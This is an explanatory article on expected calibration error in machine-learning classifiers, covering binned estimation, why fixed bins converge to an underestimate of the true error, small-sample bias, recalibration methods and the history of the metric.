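# Why binned estimates of expected calibration error are inconsistent, and what the verified calibration work showed

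## What is expected calibration error, and how is it computed with bins?

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between the probabilities a model states and the frequencies of the events they describe. Machine-learning researchers use it mostly on classifiers, programs that assign an input to a category and attach a probability to the choice, such as a 0.9 probability that a scan shows a tumour. Because the true frequencies can't be observed directly, researchers estimate ECE by sorting predictions into bins and comparing the average stated probability in each bin with how often the event occurred. They call this estimate "ECE" too, so the term can mean either the model's true calibration error or an estimate of it.

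### Calibration and the true error

Suppose a weather forecaster announces a 30 percent chance of rain on 200 days. If it rains on about 60 of them, the forecaster is calibrated at 30 percent. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) defines a forecaster as well calibrated if, in the long run, events occur as often as forecast for every probability the forecaster uses.

In symbols, let X be the input and let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The model f gives each input a score, s = f(x), which is its probability for the event. The calibration function is the true frequency of the event among all cases that get the score s:

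$$\eta(s) = E[\,Y \mid f(X) = s\,]$$

A calibrated model has η(s) = s at every score it gives. If rain follows 45 percent of the "30 percent" forecasts, then η(0.3) = 0.45 and the gap at that score is 0.15. True ECE is the average size of the gap, with each score counting as often as the model gives it:

$$\text{true ECE} = E\,|\,f(X) - \eta(f(X))\,|$$

Squared calibration error averages the square of the gap instead, and its square root is the root-mean-square calibration error. For example, if a model gives 0.9 to half its cases and 0.6 to the other half, and the true frequencies are 0.8 and 0.6, its true ECE is 0.05, its squared calibration error is 0.005 and its root-mean-square error is about 0.07. Papers differ in which of these they report. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, take the square root, but Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach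 for Measuring Calibration*, do not, so two papers could report 0.07 and 0.005 for the same model.

A low calibration error does not make a forecaster good. Someone who looks up how often it rains in a town and forecasts that percentage every morning is perfectly calibrated. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) remark in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* that such a forecaster is no use to anyone who already knows the town's climate.

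A rain forecast concerns a single event, but an image classifier with a thousand categories gives a thousand probabilities per picture. The usual shortcut is to keep only the highest as the score and treat the model's top answer being right as the event. This is called top-label calibration, and it reduces any classification problem to right or wrong. It also discards a lot of information. In *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) constructed a three-category model that makes six different predictions equally often, each with a top score of 0.6. Depending on the prediction, the top answer is right 50, 60 or 70 percent of the time. These rates average 60 percent, so the model counts as perfectly calibrated on its top label, although four of the six predictions have the wrong top probability.

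### Why the calibration function is out of reach

DeGroot and Fienberg assumed that forecasters choose from a finite set of probabilities, such as multiples of ten percent. This makes η easy to estimate. For a forecast of 30 percent, the estimate is the fraction of days with that forecast on which it rained.

A neural network's scores can vary continuously. It might give one image 0.8314 and the next 0.8297, so almost every score in a test set of 10,000 images occurs exactly once. The data then contain only one outcome for each of these scores, a 0 or a 1, while η(s) could be anything in between. For this reason, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) wrote in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the probability in the definition cannot be computed from finitely many samples and has to be approximated.

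Using the lone outcome at a score s as an estimate of η(s) can greatly overstate the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model's scores all lie very close to 0.7, about 70 percent of the outcomes are 1, at a distance of about 0.3 from the score, and the other 30 percent are 0, at a distance of about 0.7. The average distance is about 0.42, even though the model's true ECE is zero.

So to learn anything about η(0.8314), we have to use outcomes from neighbouring scores, and the simplest way to do that is binning. Using neighbouring outcomes is reliable only if η changes slowly from one score to the next, which Kumar and colleagues point out nobody can verify in practice.

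### The binned recipe

The computation needs n labelled cases that played no part in training.

1. For each case, record the score and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not).
2. Cut the range from 0 to 1 into B intervals, the bins, and put each case into the bin that contains its score.
3. In each bin b, which holds n_b cases, compute the average score s̄_b and the fraction of cases in which the event happened, ȳ_b.
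4. Take the absolute difference between the two, weight it by the bin's share of the cases, and add up over the bins.

$$\widehat{\text{ECE}} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\bar{y}_b - \bar{s}_b\,\bigr|$$

Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate because it uses sample averages in place of population averages. The same formula with each bin's exact average score and event frequency in the population gives the binned calibration error. Neither quantity is the true ECE, which is defined without bins.

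Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives an example small enough to do by hand. A model labels nine pictures as cat, dog or toad, and its top answer is right for six of them. With five bins of width 0.2, the two lowest stay empty and the others fill up like this:

| Bin | Top scores (✓ right, ✗ wrong) | Average score | Fraction right | Gap | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
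| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.51 ✗, 0.58 ✓ | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 | 2/9 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.63 ✗, 0.64 ✓, 0.70 ✓, 0.78 ✓ | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.062 | 4/9 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.83 ✓, 0.85 ✓, 0.92 ✗ | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 3/9 |

Multiplying each gap by its share gives 0.010, 0.028 and 0.067, and the plug-in estimate is their sum, 0.104. (Pavlovic's text also gives 0.10445 as the score of a perfectly calibrated model, which must be a mistake for 0.) The model is overconfident in the top bin, where its scores exceed its accuracy, and underconfident in the middle one. The estimate doesn't show this difference because it uses the absolute value of each gap.

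The estimate depends heavily on the bins. For the same nine predictions, ten bins of width 0.1 give 0.176. A single bin from 0 to 1 gives 0.049, the difference between the model's average score of 0.716 and its overall accuracy of 0.667. Putting each prediction in its own bin gives 0.409, because each score is then compared with a single outcome. Nine predictions are far too few to judge a model by. Although someone still has to choose B when there are thousands of predictions, the estimates are usually closer together.

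The placement of the bin boundaries also affects the estimate. The table uses equal-width bins, which each cover the same range of scores. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of cases, so their boundaries depend on the data. Sorting the nine scores and dividing them into three groups of three gives an estimate of 0.244, more than twice the table's estimate, which also comes from three occupied bins. The main practical complaint about equal-width bins is that modern classifiers tend to give high scores, so most cases fall in the last few bins while the others hold few or none. When one category is much rarer than the other, the high bins can also be the empty ones. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a 2026 paper on reading tissue slides, uses equal-mass bins to avoid that.

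The bin averages can also be plotted as a reliability diagram, with each bin's average score on the horizontal axis and the fraction of its predictions that were right on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points fall on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's fall below it. Guo and colleagues drew these diagrams for two networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The points for LeNet, an old five-layer design, stayed near the diagonal. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average score was well above its accuracy. The diagram shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, which ECE does not, but it doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from very few of them.

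### Bias and consistency

The bias of an estimator is the difference between its average over many freshly drawn test sets of the same size and the true value. An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the test set size n goes to infinity.

An estimator can be unbiased but inconsistent, or biased but consistent. Suppose someone tosses a coin a thousand times to estimate its chance of heads, but reports only the first toss, as 0 or 1. This estimate is unbiased because its average over many repetitions is exactly the chance of heads, but it is inconsistent because more tosses never improve it. If they instead report the fraction of heads plus 1/n, where n is the number of tosses, the estimate is biased because it is too high by 1/n on average, but it is consistent because it converges to the chance of heads as n grows.

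Guo and colleagues note that the fraction of correct predictions in a bin is an unbiased and consistent estimate of how often the model is right when its score falls in that bin. But that frequency is an average of η over the whole bin, while true ECE is defined using η at each score separately. With a fixed set of bins, the binned estimate can therefore converge to the wrong value.

Two errors separate the reported figure from the true ECE. The discretisation gap is the true ECE minus the binned calibration error, and it would remain even with unlimited data. Sampling bias is the average amount by which the plug-in estimate exceeds the binned calibration error because the bin averages are noisy. The discretisation gap lowers the reported number, while sampling bias raises it.

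### Three ways to recalibrate a model

Researchers who find a model miscalibrated usually recalibrate it rather than retrain it. Recalibration uses held-out labelled data to learn a correction that maps the model's scores to better ones.

Platt scaling takes the model's raw output z, the number the model would ordinarily convert into a probability, and returns σ(az + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the S-shaped logistic function. The two parameters, a and b, are fitted by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the outcomes in the held-out data most probable. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the probability for a raw output of 2 falls from 0.88 to 0.73. John Platt devised the method for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose outputs are not probabilities. Naeini and Cooper (2016) object in *Binary classifier calibration using an ensemble of linear trend estimation*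 that the S-shape is restrictive and rarely fits the true pattern.

Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling as a simplification of Platt's method for many categories. A neural network produces one raw output per category and converts these outputs to probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling first divides every raw output by the same positive number T, its only parameter. For example, raw outputs of 4, 2 and 0 give the top category a probability of 0.87 without scaling and 0.67 with T = 2. The order of the categories doesn't change, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same.

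Histogram binning sorts the held-out scores into bins, computes how often the event happened in each, and replaces every new score with the frequency for its bin. If the nine pictures above were the held-out data, every future score between 0.8 and 1 would become 0.67. These bins are part of the model, whereas ECE uses bins only for evaluation. A model recalibrated with B bins can give at most B different scores, so each score recurs many times, as in DeGroot and Fienberg's setting, where forecasts come from a finite set. Platt and temperature scaling instead fit a curve and leave the scores continuous.

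Guo and colleagues reported that a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 16.5 percent before recalibration, 2.7 percent after histogram binning and 1.3 percent after temperature scaling. All three are plug-in estimates with 15 bins.

### From weather forecasts to fifteen bins

Meteorologists computed nearly the same quantity decades before machine learning researchers did. Their standard measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) split it into the uncertainty of the weather, the reliability of the forecasts, and their resolution, which is how well they separate occasions with different outcomes. To compute the reliability term, one groups forecasts with the same probability, squares the difference between that probability and the observed frequency in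 each group, and averages the squares, weighted by group size. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert describe this term as the weighted error of the reliability curve. Replacing the square with an absolute value gives the binned ECE formula.

DeGroot and Fienberg generalised the split to any proper scoring rule, meaning any rule that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they believe. They proved that the overall score under such a rule is the sum of a calibration part and a part that measures how informative the forecasts are. Their forecasters still chose from a finite set of forecasts, so each distinct forecast had its own group in the formula and grouping lost no information.

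Bins in the modern sense, intervals that group different scores together, entered machine learning as a way to correct a classifier's probabilities. In *Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers*, Zadrozny and Elkan (2001) wanted to help a charity decide whom to write to. Each letter cost $0.68, so it was worth sending only if the chance of a donation times its likely size exceeded that amount. The charity therefore needed accurate probabilities, not just a ranking of donors. Zadrozny and Elkan sorted the 95,412 training records by the classifier's score, divided them into ten bins of equal size, and used each bin's donation rate as the new probability, a method called histogram binning. They judged the results by squared error, log-loss, lift charts and the charity's profit, but did not compute a binned calibration error.

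Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, at the University of Pittsburgh, introduced the name "Expected Calibration Error" in a January 2014 preprint, *Binary Classifier Calibration*. Later papers usually credit it to their *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, which appeared in February 2015. The preprint and the 2015 paper both define it by the binned formula, with ten bins, alongside a "maximum calibration error" that takes the largest gap over the bins instead of the average. Neither defines a bin-free quantity for the formula to estimate. Guo and colleagues later defined one, the expectation called true ECE here, and presented the binned sum as an approximation to it.

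Guo and colleagues also raised the number of bins to 15, made them equal-width, and applied the formula to the top label of image and text classifiers, reporting results for 19 pairings of model and dataset. Later papers reused this setting in whole or in part. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge*, a 2022 paper on tracing engineered DNA to the laboratory that made it, uses 15 equal-width bins, "Following Guo et al." The 2026 oral cancer paper also uses 15 bins, but of a different kind. When most of the recalibration methods failed to improve a classifier of Reuters news articles whose ECE was already below one percent, Guo and colleagues acknowledged that their binning scheme might have affected the measurement.

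## Why does a fixed set of bins converge to the wrong number?

If a model's scores are too high in one part of a bin and too low in another, the errors cancel in the bin's averages and the bin looks calibrated. A larger test set makes the averages more precise but doesn't undo the cancellation. With fixed bins, the plug-in estimate therefore converges to the binned calibration error, which is never above the true ECE and can be far below it.

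### Five bins against ten

Suppose a model's scores are uniformly distributed between 0.4 and 0.6, and the event always happens when the score is below 0.5 and never when it is above. The calibration function is then 1 below 0.5 and 0 above it. A score of 0.42 is too low by 0.58, and a score of 0.58 is too high by the same amount. On each side of 0.5, the size of the error ranges from 0.5 to 0.6 and averages 0.55, so the true ECE is 0.55.

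With five equal-width bins, every score falls in the bin from 0.4 to 0.6. The average score there is 0.5 and the event happens in half the cases, so the binned calibration error is 0. Ten bins split these scores at 0.5. The bin below 0.5 has an average score of 0.45 and an event frequency of 1, and the bin above it has an average score of 0.55 and an event frequency of 0. The difference is 0.55 in both bins, so the binned error equals the true ECE.

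More data makes the five-bin estimate worse by moving it further from the true value of 0.55. Chance keeps the estimate slightly above 0 on any actual test set, but its average falls from about 0.044 with 100 cases to 0.0044 with 10,000 and 0.0004 with a million.

Other numbers of equal-width bins give other limits for the same model:

| Equal-width bins | Bins that contain scores | Binned calibration error | Discretisation gap |
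|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.550 | 0 |
| 15 | 3 | 0.378 | 0.172 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.550 | 0 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.448 | 0.102 |
| 101 | 21 | 0.525 | 0.025 |

An odd number of bins always leaves one bin centred on 0.5, and the errors inside it cancel. The usual 15 bins miss almost a third of the error. A fixed number of equal-mass bins has the same weakness, because the boundaries converge to fixed quantiles of the scores. Three equal-mass bins would end up with the same boundaries as the three occupied bins in the 15-bin row, and the same value, 0.378.

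This model ranks its cases backwards, which a trained classifier is unlikely to do, but the errors can also cancel in a model that ranks them correctly. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally likely inputs. One scores just under 0.5 and its event never happens, and the other scores just over 0.5 and its event always happens. Predicting the event whenever the score exceeds 0.5 is therefore always correct, but with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 the true ECE is 0.49. Equal-width bins give 0.49 if their number is even, but 0 if it is odd and below 50, because both scores then fall in the same bin.

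Błasiok and colleagues criticize both the true ECE and the binned estimate for this. Moving both scores by 0.01, to exactly 0.5, makes the model perfectly calibrated and drops the true ECE from 0.49 to 0. Someone who cares about how far the scores would have to move might well prefer the estimate from an odd number of bins, but that estimate is still wrong as an approximation of the true ECE.

### Where the estimate converges

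Let S = f(X) be the score of a random case, and let r(s) = s − η(s) be the signed error at score s, which is positive where the score is too high. Let p_b be the probability that S falls in bin b.

As the test set grows, the law of large numbers takes the bin's share of the cases, n_b/n, to p_b. It takes the average score s̄_b to the expected score in the bin, and the event fraction ȳ_b to the probability of the event in the bin, which is the average of η there. The plug-in estimate is a continuous function of these averages, and their number stays the same because B does. The estimate therefore converges to the same function of the limits, which is the binned calibration error:

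$$\widehat{\text{ECE}} \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b\,\bigl|\,E[\,r(S) \mid S \in \text{bin } b\,]\,\bigr|$$

Chatterjee and Barber bound how fast the squared version of the estimate converges. For any B bins chosen in advance, the estimate's expected value lies within B/n of the squared binned error. The estimate itself lies within √(18 ln(2/δ)/n) of its expected value with probability at least 1 − δ. For 15 bins and a million cases, the two bounds add up to less than 0.01 at 95 percent confidence. Neither bound depends on the model or the population, so they guarantee convergence to the binned error, but not to the true error.

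### Why the limit cannot exceed the true ECE

True ECE uses the same errors but takes absolute values before averaging:

$$\text{true ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b\,E\bigl[\,|r(S)| \;\big|\; S \in \text{bin } b\,\bigr]$$

Jensen's inequality says that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. The absolute value is convex, so in every bin

$$\bigl|\,E[\,r(S) \mid S \in \text{bin } b\,]\,\bigr| \;\le\; E\bigl[\,|r(S)| \;\big|\; S \in \text{bin } b\,\bigr]$$

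Multiplying by p_b and summing over the bins gives the binned calibration error on the left and the true ECE on the right. This inequality is Proposition 3.3 of Kumar and colleagues, who prove it with |r|^p in place of |r|, for every p ≥ 1, and then take the p-th root. The root preserves the order, so the inequality also holds for the root-mean-square error.

"Verified Uncertainty Calibration" states the result in terms of a second model, which replaces each score with the average score in its bin. The binned calibration error of the original model is the true calibration error of this coarser one. The plug-in estimate with fixed bins is therefore consistent for the coarser model's calibration error, rather than for that of the model in use.

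Binning underestimates the error in each bin by twice the smaller of o_b and u_b, where o_b is the average amount by which scores are too high and u_b is the average amount by which they are too low, each counting zero otherwise. This is because the true error in the bin is o_b + u_b, while the binned error is |o_b − u_b|. In the bin from 0.4 to 0.6 above, both averages are 0.275, so binning misses the whole error of 0.55. For squared error, the underestimate in a bin is the variance of r within it.

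The inequality holds in the limit of unlimited data. On a finite test set, sampling bias can outweigh the discretisation gap, so the plug-in estimate may lie on either side of the true ECE. According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true ECE, even on average.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues saw this in a simulation. They drew data from two normal distributions, one per class, and scored the cases with a logistic model whose true error was about 0.56. Some estimates were too high and others too low, and underestimates seemed to become more common as the number of cases per bin grew. The discretisation gap could only be small in this test, because the model's scores are too low on one side of about 0.66 and too high on the other, so only the bin around 0.66 contains errors that can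 cancel.

### Splitting a bin can only raise the binned error

Suppose we split a bin in two, and the parts hold fractions w and 1 − w of its cases, with average signed errors r₁ and r₂. Before the split, the bin contributes |w r₁ + (1 − w) r₂| times its share of all cases. Afterwards, the two parts together contribute w|r₁| + (1 − w)|r₂| times that share, which is at least as large by the triangle inequality. Kumar and colleagues note in their appendix that if every new bin lies inside an old one, the binned error rises or stays the same, and it still cannot exceed the true error.

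Using more bins can lower the measured error if the old boundaries move. In the table, going from 5 bins to 10 or 15 splits the old bins, and the error rises from 0 to 0.55 or 0.378. Going from 10 to 15 moves boundaries, including the one at 0.5, and the error falls from 0.55 to 0.378. Someone who wants a series of ever tighter lower bounds can keep the old boundaries and add new ones, for instance by doubling the number of equal-width bins each time.

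### A counterexample for any bins chosen in advance

Ten bins work for the model above only because one of their boundaries happens to lie at 0.5. Kumar and colleagues show in Example 3.2 that any set of bins can fail, whatever their number and placement. For any bins and any model that is a continuous one-to-one function from the interval [0, 1] onto itself, they construct a population in which the binned calibration error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. The construction has three steps.

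1. Choose the inputs so that the scores are uniform between 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε, for some small ε. Because the model is continuous and invertible, suitable inputs always exist.
2. For each bin that overlaps this range, find the average score p_j in the overlap.
3. Let the event always happen for scores in the lowest fraction p_j of the overlap, and never for the rest.

The event's frequency in each bin is then p_j, the same as the average score, so the binned error is 0. But η is either 0 or 1 at every score, and every score lies within ε of 0.5, so each score differs from η by at least 0.5 − ε, which is 0.49 when ε is 0.01. Because this bound holds at every score, it also holds for the absolute error, the root-mean-square error and the errors defined with any other power.

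For ten equal-width bins and ε = 0.1, the recipe gives a population in which the event happens for scores from 0.4 to 0.445 and from 0.5 to 0.555. The average score and the event rate are both 45 percent in the lower bin and both 55 percent in the upper bin, so ten bins give an ECE of 0, while the true ECE is about 0.52. Twenty bins would give 0.475 for this population, but the same recipe produces another population for which twenty bins give 0.

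The argument fixes the bins first, then chooses a population for which they give the wrong number. For any given model and population, fine enough bins would bring the binned error close to the true error, but nobody can tell how fine they must be without knowing η. Using smaller bins as the data grow can avoid the problem under some conditions on η.

Chatterjee and Barber construct a less extreme example than a calibration function that jumps between 0 and 1. In theirs, the true frequency is always a fixed distance above or below the score, switching sides in a regular pattern. With scores from 0.2 to 0.8, a distance of 0.2 and 25 cycles of the pattern, the squared calibration error is 0.04. Dividing the scores into any ten intervals gives a binned value of at most 0.016, or at most 0.0016 with 250 cycles.

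It is harder to say how often anything like this occurs in practice. Chatterjee and Barber expect r to be well behaved for most classifiers, because the functions that classifiers learn are typically smooth or monotone. This is plausible but not conclusive, since η depends on the population as well as the model, and the model in Example 3.2 is already continuous.

The calibration error lost by binning also has a limit, which depends on the scores in the bin. If they are all close to s, the loss is at most about 2s(1 − s), which occurs when η is 1 for a fraction s of the cases and 0 for the rest. This is 0.5 at a score of 0.5, 0.18 at 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99. A modern image classifier gives mostly high scores, so binning cannot lower its estimated error by anywhere near 0.49. But a loss of 0.02 would still be more than the calibration error of 0.013 that Guo and colleagues reported for their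 ResNet after temperature scaling.

### When the bins lose nothing

Theorem 2 of Vaicenavicius and colleagues gives the exact condition for the discretisation gap to be zero, and this condition differs between the absolute and the squared error.

For the absolute error, a fixed set of bins gives the right limit only if r doesn't change sign within any bin. The size of r can still vary, because values with the same sign don't cancel. If a network is overconfident at every score, any set of bins gives the right limit, even a single bin from 0 to 1, and the network's true ECE is its average score minus its accuracy. Fixed bins therefore work best on the raw, uniformly overconfident networks that made calibration a popular subject.

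Fixed bins are more likely to underestimate calibration error after recalibration. Platt scaling, for example, fits an intercept by maximum likelihood, which makes the average score equal the event's overall frequency in the held-out data. If the recalibrated model is still miscalibrated on similar data, some of its scores must be too high and others too low. A bin underestimates the error only if r changes sign inside it. If η is continuous and crosses the diagonal only once or twice, only one or two bins are affected, and r is small near each crossing. With many crossings, the underestimate can be large. To test whether this happens in a real model, Kumar and colleagues measured the calibration error of a Platt-scaled ImageNet classifier with increasing numbers of bins.

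The binned squared error equals the true squared error only if r is constant within each bin, because binning removes the variance of r within bins. A model with continuous scores rarely meets this condition. In the running example with ten bins, r keeps its sign within each bin, so the binned absolute error is exactly right. But r also varies by 0.1 within each bin, so the binned squared error is 0.3025 when the true value is 0.3033.

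*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports the same asymmetry for a different kind of estimator, which fits a recalibration map and then measures how much the map improves the predictions. The map has to recover η itself to get the squared error right, but for the absolute error it only has to move each score in the right direction.

A model with finitely many scores meets both conditions if each score has its own bin, because r then takes only one value per bin. The plug-in estimate is therefore consistent for the forecasters of DeGroot and Fienberg, and for a model recalibrated by histogram binning, when their scores are binned this way. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that with K possible values and n cases, the average error in estimating the underlying frequencies is at most proportional to √(K/n), whatever the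 population. The separate bins are essential. The two-input model of Błasiok and colleagues has two scores, and an odd number of bins puts both in the same bin.

### Who showed it first

Recent papers often cite Kumar and colleagues for the inconsistency of binned ECE, but Vaicenavicius and colleagues published a proof seven months earlier, in February 2019. Their Theorem 2 shows that, for any finite set of bins chosen independently of the data, the limit of the estimate is at most the true error, with probability one. The theorem covers every continuous convex measure of distance, and whole vectors of class probabilities as well as single scores. They call the popular estimator "asymptotically inconsistent in many situations with a negative asymptotic bias".

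Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their Proposition 3.3 is "similar to Theorem 2 in recent work", which they cite. They never call the binned estimate inconsistent in their main text. They write that the calibration error of models with continuous scores is "underestimated" and "unmeasurable with a finite number of bins". Proposition 3.3 and Example 3.2 both compare population quantities and don't involve samples. Inconsistency follows from adding the law of large numbers, so it isn't a mistake to cite them for it. Their own contribution was to show how large the underestimate can be for any choice of bins, and to look for it in real classifiers.

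Papers therefore cite the inconsistency result differently. The introduction of *V-ECE* calls ECE "biased and inconsistent" and credits Kumar and colleagues and a 2022 paper by Roelofs and colleagues. Its related work section adds Vaicenavicius and colleagues. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) credits Vaicenavicius and colleagues alone for the inconsistency result, for both equal-width and equal-mass bins, and cites Kumar and colleagues for reducing the bias. *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator* (2022) uses the phrase "asymptotically inconsistent in many cases", which is close to the original wording.

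The qualification "in many cases" is needed because fixed bins do work when each of the model's scores has its own bin. *Optimizing Estimators of Squared Calibration Errors in Classification* (2024) cites Vaicenavicius and colleagues for the slightly too strong claim that the binned estimate of the squared error converges to the true value only with an adaptive binning scheme. The word "consistent" can also mislead, because Błasiok and colleagues use it for a property of the calibration measure that doesn't involve sample size. They call a measure consistent if it stays within polynomial bounds of the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated model.

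## Why does the estimate run too high on small samples, and how far can that be corrected?

Even a perfectly calibrated model almost never gets a plug-in estimate of zero. Chance moves the event frequency in each bin away from the average score, and the formula counts every deviation as calibration error. This sampling bias grows with the number of bins and shrinks with the number of cases. A correction from meteorology removes nearly all of the bias for the squared error. Correcting the absolute error is harder, and neither correction recovers errors that cancel inside a bin.

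### Why a calibrated model gets a positive reading

Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 cases a score of 0.5. The event happens in half of such cases in the long run, but the chance that it happens in exactly 50 of these 100 is only about 8 percent. With 46 or 54 events, the gap between score and frequency is 0.04. Over many test sets, the absolute gap averages about 0.04, even though the signed gap averages zero because too many events are as likely as too few.

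Averaging over ten bins like this one doesn't remove the noise, because each bin contributes a positive gap of about 0.04, so the weighted average is also about 0.04. If we sort the same 1,000 cases into a hundred bins of ten, the average estimate rises to about 0.12, because the frequency among ten cases is typically further from one half than the frequency among a hundred.

### The bias of the squared estimate

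The squared version has an exact formula, which follows from a decomposition by Kumar and colleagues. They consider a model with B distinct scores, so that each bin b contains a single score s_b. Let y_b be the true frequency of the event in the bin and ȳ_b the observed one. The observed gap s_b − ȳ_b is the true gap s_b − y_b minus the noise ȳ_b − y_b. Squaring it and adding up over the bins gives three terms:

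$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(s_b-\bar y_b)^2 = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(s_b-y_b)^2 \;-\; 2\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(s_b-y_b)(\bar y_b-y_b) \;+\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar y_b-y_b)^2$$

Now average each term over many test sets. The first gives the model's squared calibration error, because n_b/n is on average the probability of bin b. The second gives zero, because ȳ_b is an unbiased estimate of y_b however many cases the bin receives. The third can't be negative, so it is the source of the bias. The variance of ȳ_b is y_b(1 − y_b)/n_b, and the weight n_b/n cancels the n_b in the denominator:

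$$\text{sampling bias} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{y_b(1-y_b)}{n} \;\le\; \frac{B}{4n}$$

(A bin that receives no cases adds nothing, so the formula is slightly too high when some bins are likely to be empty.)

Because n_b cancels, a bin with ten cases adds as much bias as a bin with a thousand if the event is equally frequent in both. The bias a bin adds depends on how often the event happens in it, and is 0.25/n at 50 percent, 0.09/n at 90 percent, and about 0.01/n at 99 percent.

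The bias also doesn't depend on how miscalibrated the model is. With ten bins at frequencies near 0.5 and 1,000 cases, it is 0.0025 for every model. But it raises the root-mean-square error much more for well-calibrated models than for poorly calibrated ones. The estimate is about 0.05 for a perfectly calibrated model and about 0.206 for a model whose true value is 0.2.

With fixed bins, the bias disappears as the sample size n grows. Chatterjee and Barber note that it also disappears when the number of bins grows, as long as it grows more slowly than n.

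### The bias of the absolute estimate

The absolute version has no such tidy formula, but a normal approximation works well unless the bins are very small. The noise in bin b has standard deviation σ_b = √(y_b(1 − y_b)/n_b), and the absolute value of normal noise averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. For a calibrated model with B equal-mass bins, all with frequencies close to y, this gives

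$$E\bigl[\widehat{\text{ECE}}\bigr] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{y(1-y)\,B}{n}}$$

Four times as many cases halve the reading, and four times as many bins double it. These are the average readings for perfectly calibrated models, with exact binomial values for the bins of ten cases:

| Equal-mass bins | n = 1,000, scores near 0.5 | n = 1,000, scores near 0.9 | n = 10,000, scores near 0.5 | n = 10,000, scores near 0.9 |
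|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.024 | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| 15 | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.123 | 0.070 | 0.040 | 0.024 |

Guo and colleagues reported an estimate of 0.013 for their temperature-scaled ResNet, using 15 bins and 10,000 test images. That is between the two 15-bin values for perfectly calibrated models at that sample size. The comparison is rough, since their bins had equal width and their scores were spread out, but an estimate this low gives little evidence about whether any miscalibration is left.

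The absolute estimate is less biased when a bin has a real gap, because noise inflates the average absolute gap only when it is strong enough to flip the gap's sign. The excess falls from 0.80σ_b when there is no true gap to about 0.17σ_b when the gap equals the noise level, σ_b, and to about 0.02σ_b when the gap is twice that. The estimate of binned calibration error is therefore nearly unbiased for a badly miscalibrated network, but may be mostly noise for its recalibrated version. Comparing the two will then understate how much the recalibration helped.

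*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* proves that the plug-in estimate is, on average, never below the binned calibration error. With B equal-width bins and n cases, its average distance from that error is at most √(2B ln 2/n). For ten bins and 1,000 cases, this bound is about 0.12, three times the 0.04 in the table, but the bound holds for every model and population.

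### How large is the bias with realistic scores?

Real classifiers don't give every case a score near 0.5, so Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias using the outputs of ten image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. They fitted a smooth distribution to each model's top scores and a smooth increasing curve to its calibration function. From these curves, they computed the true calibration error and drew 1,000 synthetic test sets of a given size, then compared the average estimate with the true value. They used root-mean-square error throughout.

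Equal-mass bins gave less bias than equal-width bins on all three datasets, most clearly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the scores cluster near 1. Roelofs and colleagues attribute this to poor estimates from the sparse lower bins under equal-width binning. The formula for the squared bias is consistent with this explanation. Equal-width bins always include some in the middle of the range, where each occupied bin can add as much as 0.25/n even if it holds only a few cases. With a confident classifier, nearly all equal-mass bins lie close to 1, where each adds very little.

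The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, and even with 5,000 cases the equal-width estimate could still be off by 2 percentage points. This agrees with the formula. If 15 equal-width bins cover the range from 0 to 1 and all are occupied, the y_b(1 − y_b) terms for a calibrated model add up to about 2.5, and the square root of 2.5/5,000 is 0.022. At 200 cases the same calculation gives 0.11. In the simulations at that size, an estimate of 12 percent could come from a true error of 5 or 8 percent, depending on how the scores were distributed, so the same correction can't be subtracted from every published figure.

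Roelofs and colleagues also asked how much data a test needs to detect miscalibration if it may raise a false alarm for only 5 percent of calibrated models. Detecting an error of 2 percent took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500, the test reliably detected only errors above 10 percent. The researchers therefore warn about training methods that reduce an estimated calibration error on each small batch of data. One study they cite uses batches of 128 examples. By the formula above, a perfectly calibrated model with scores near 0.9 would have an average estimated error of about 0.08 on such a batch with 15 equal-mass bins.

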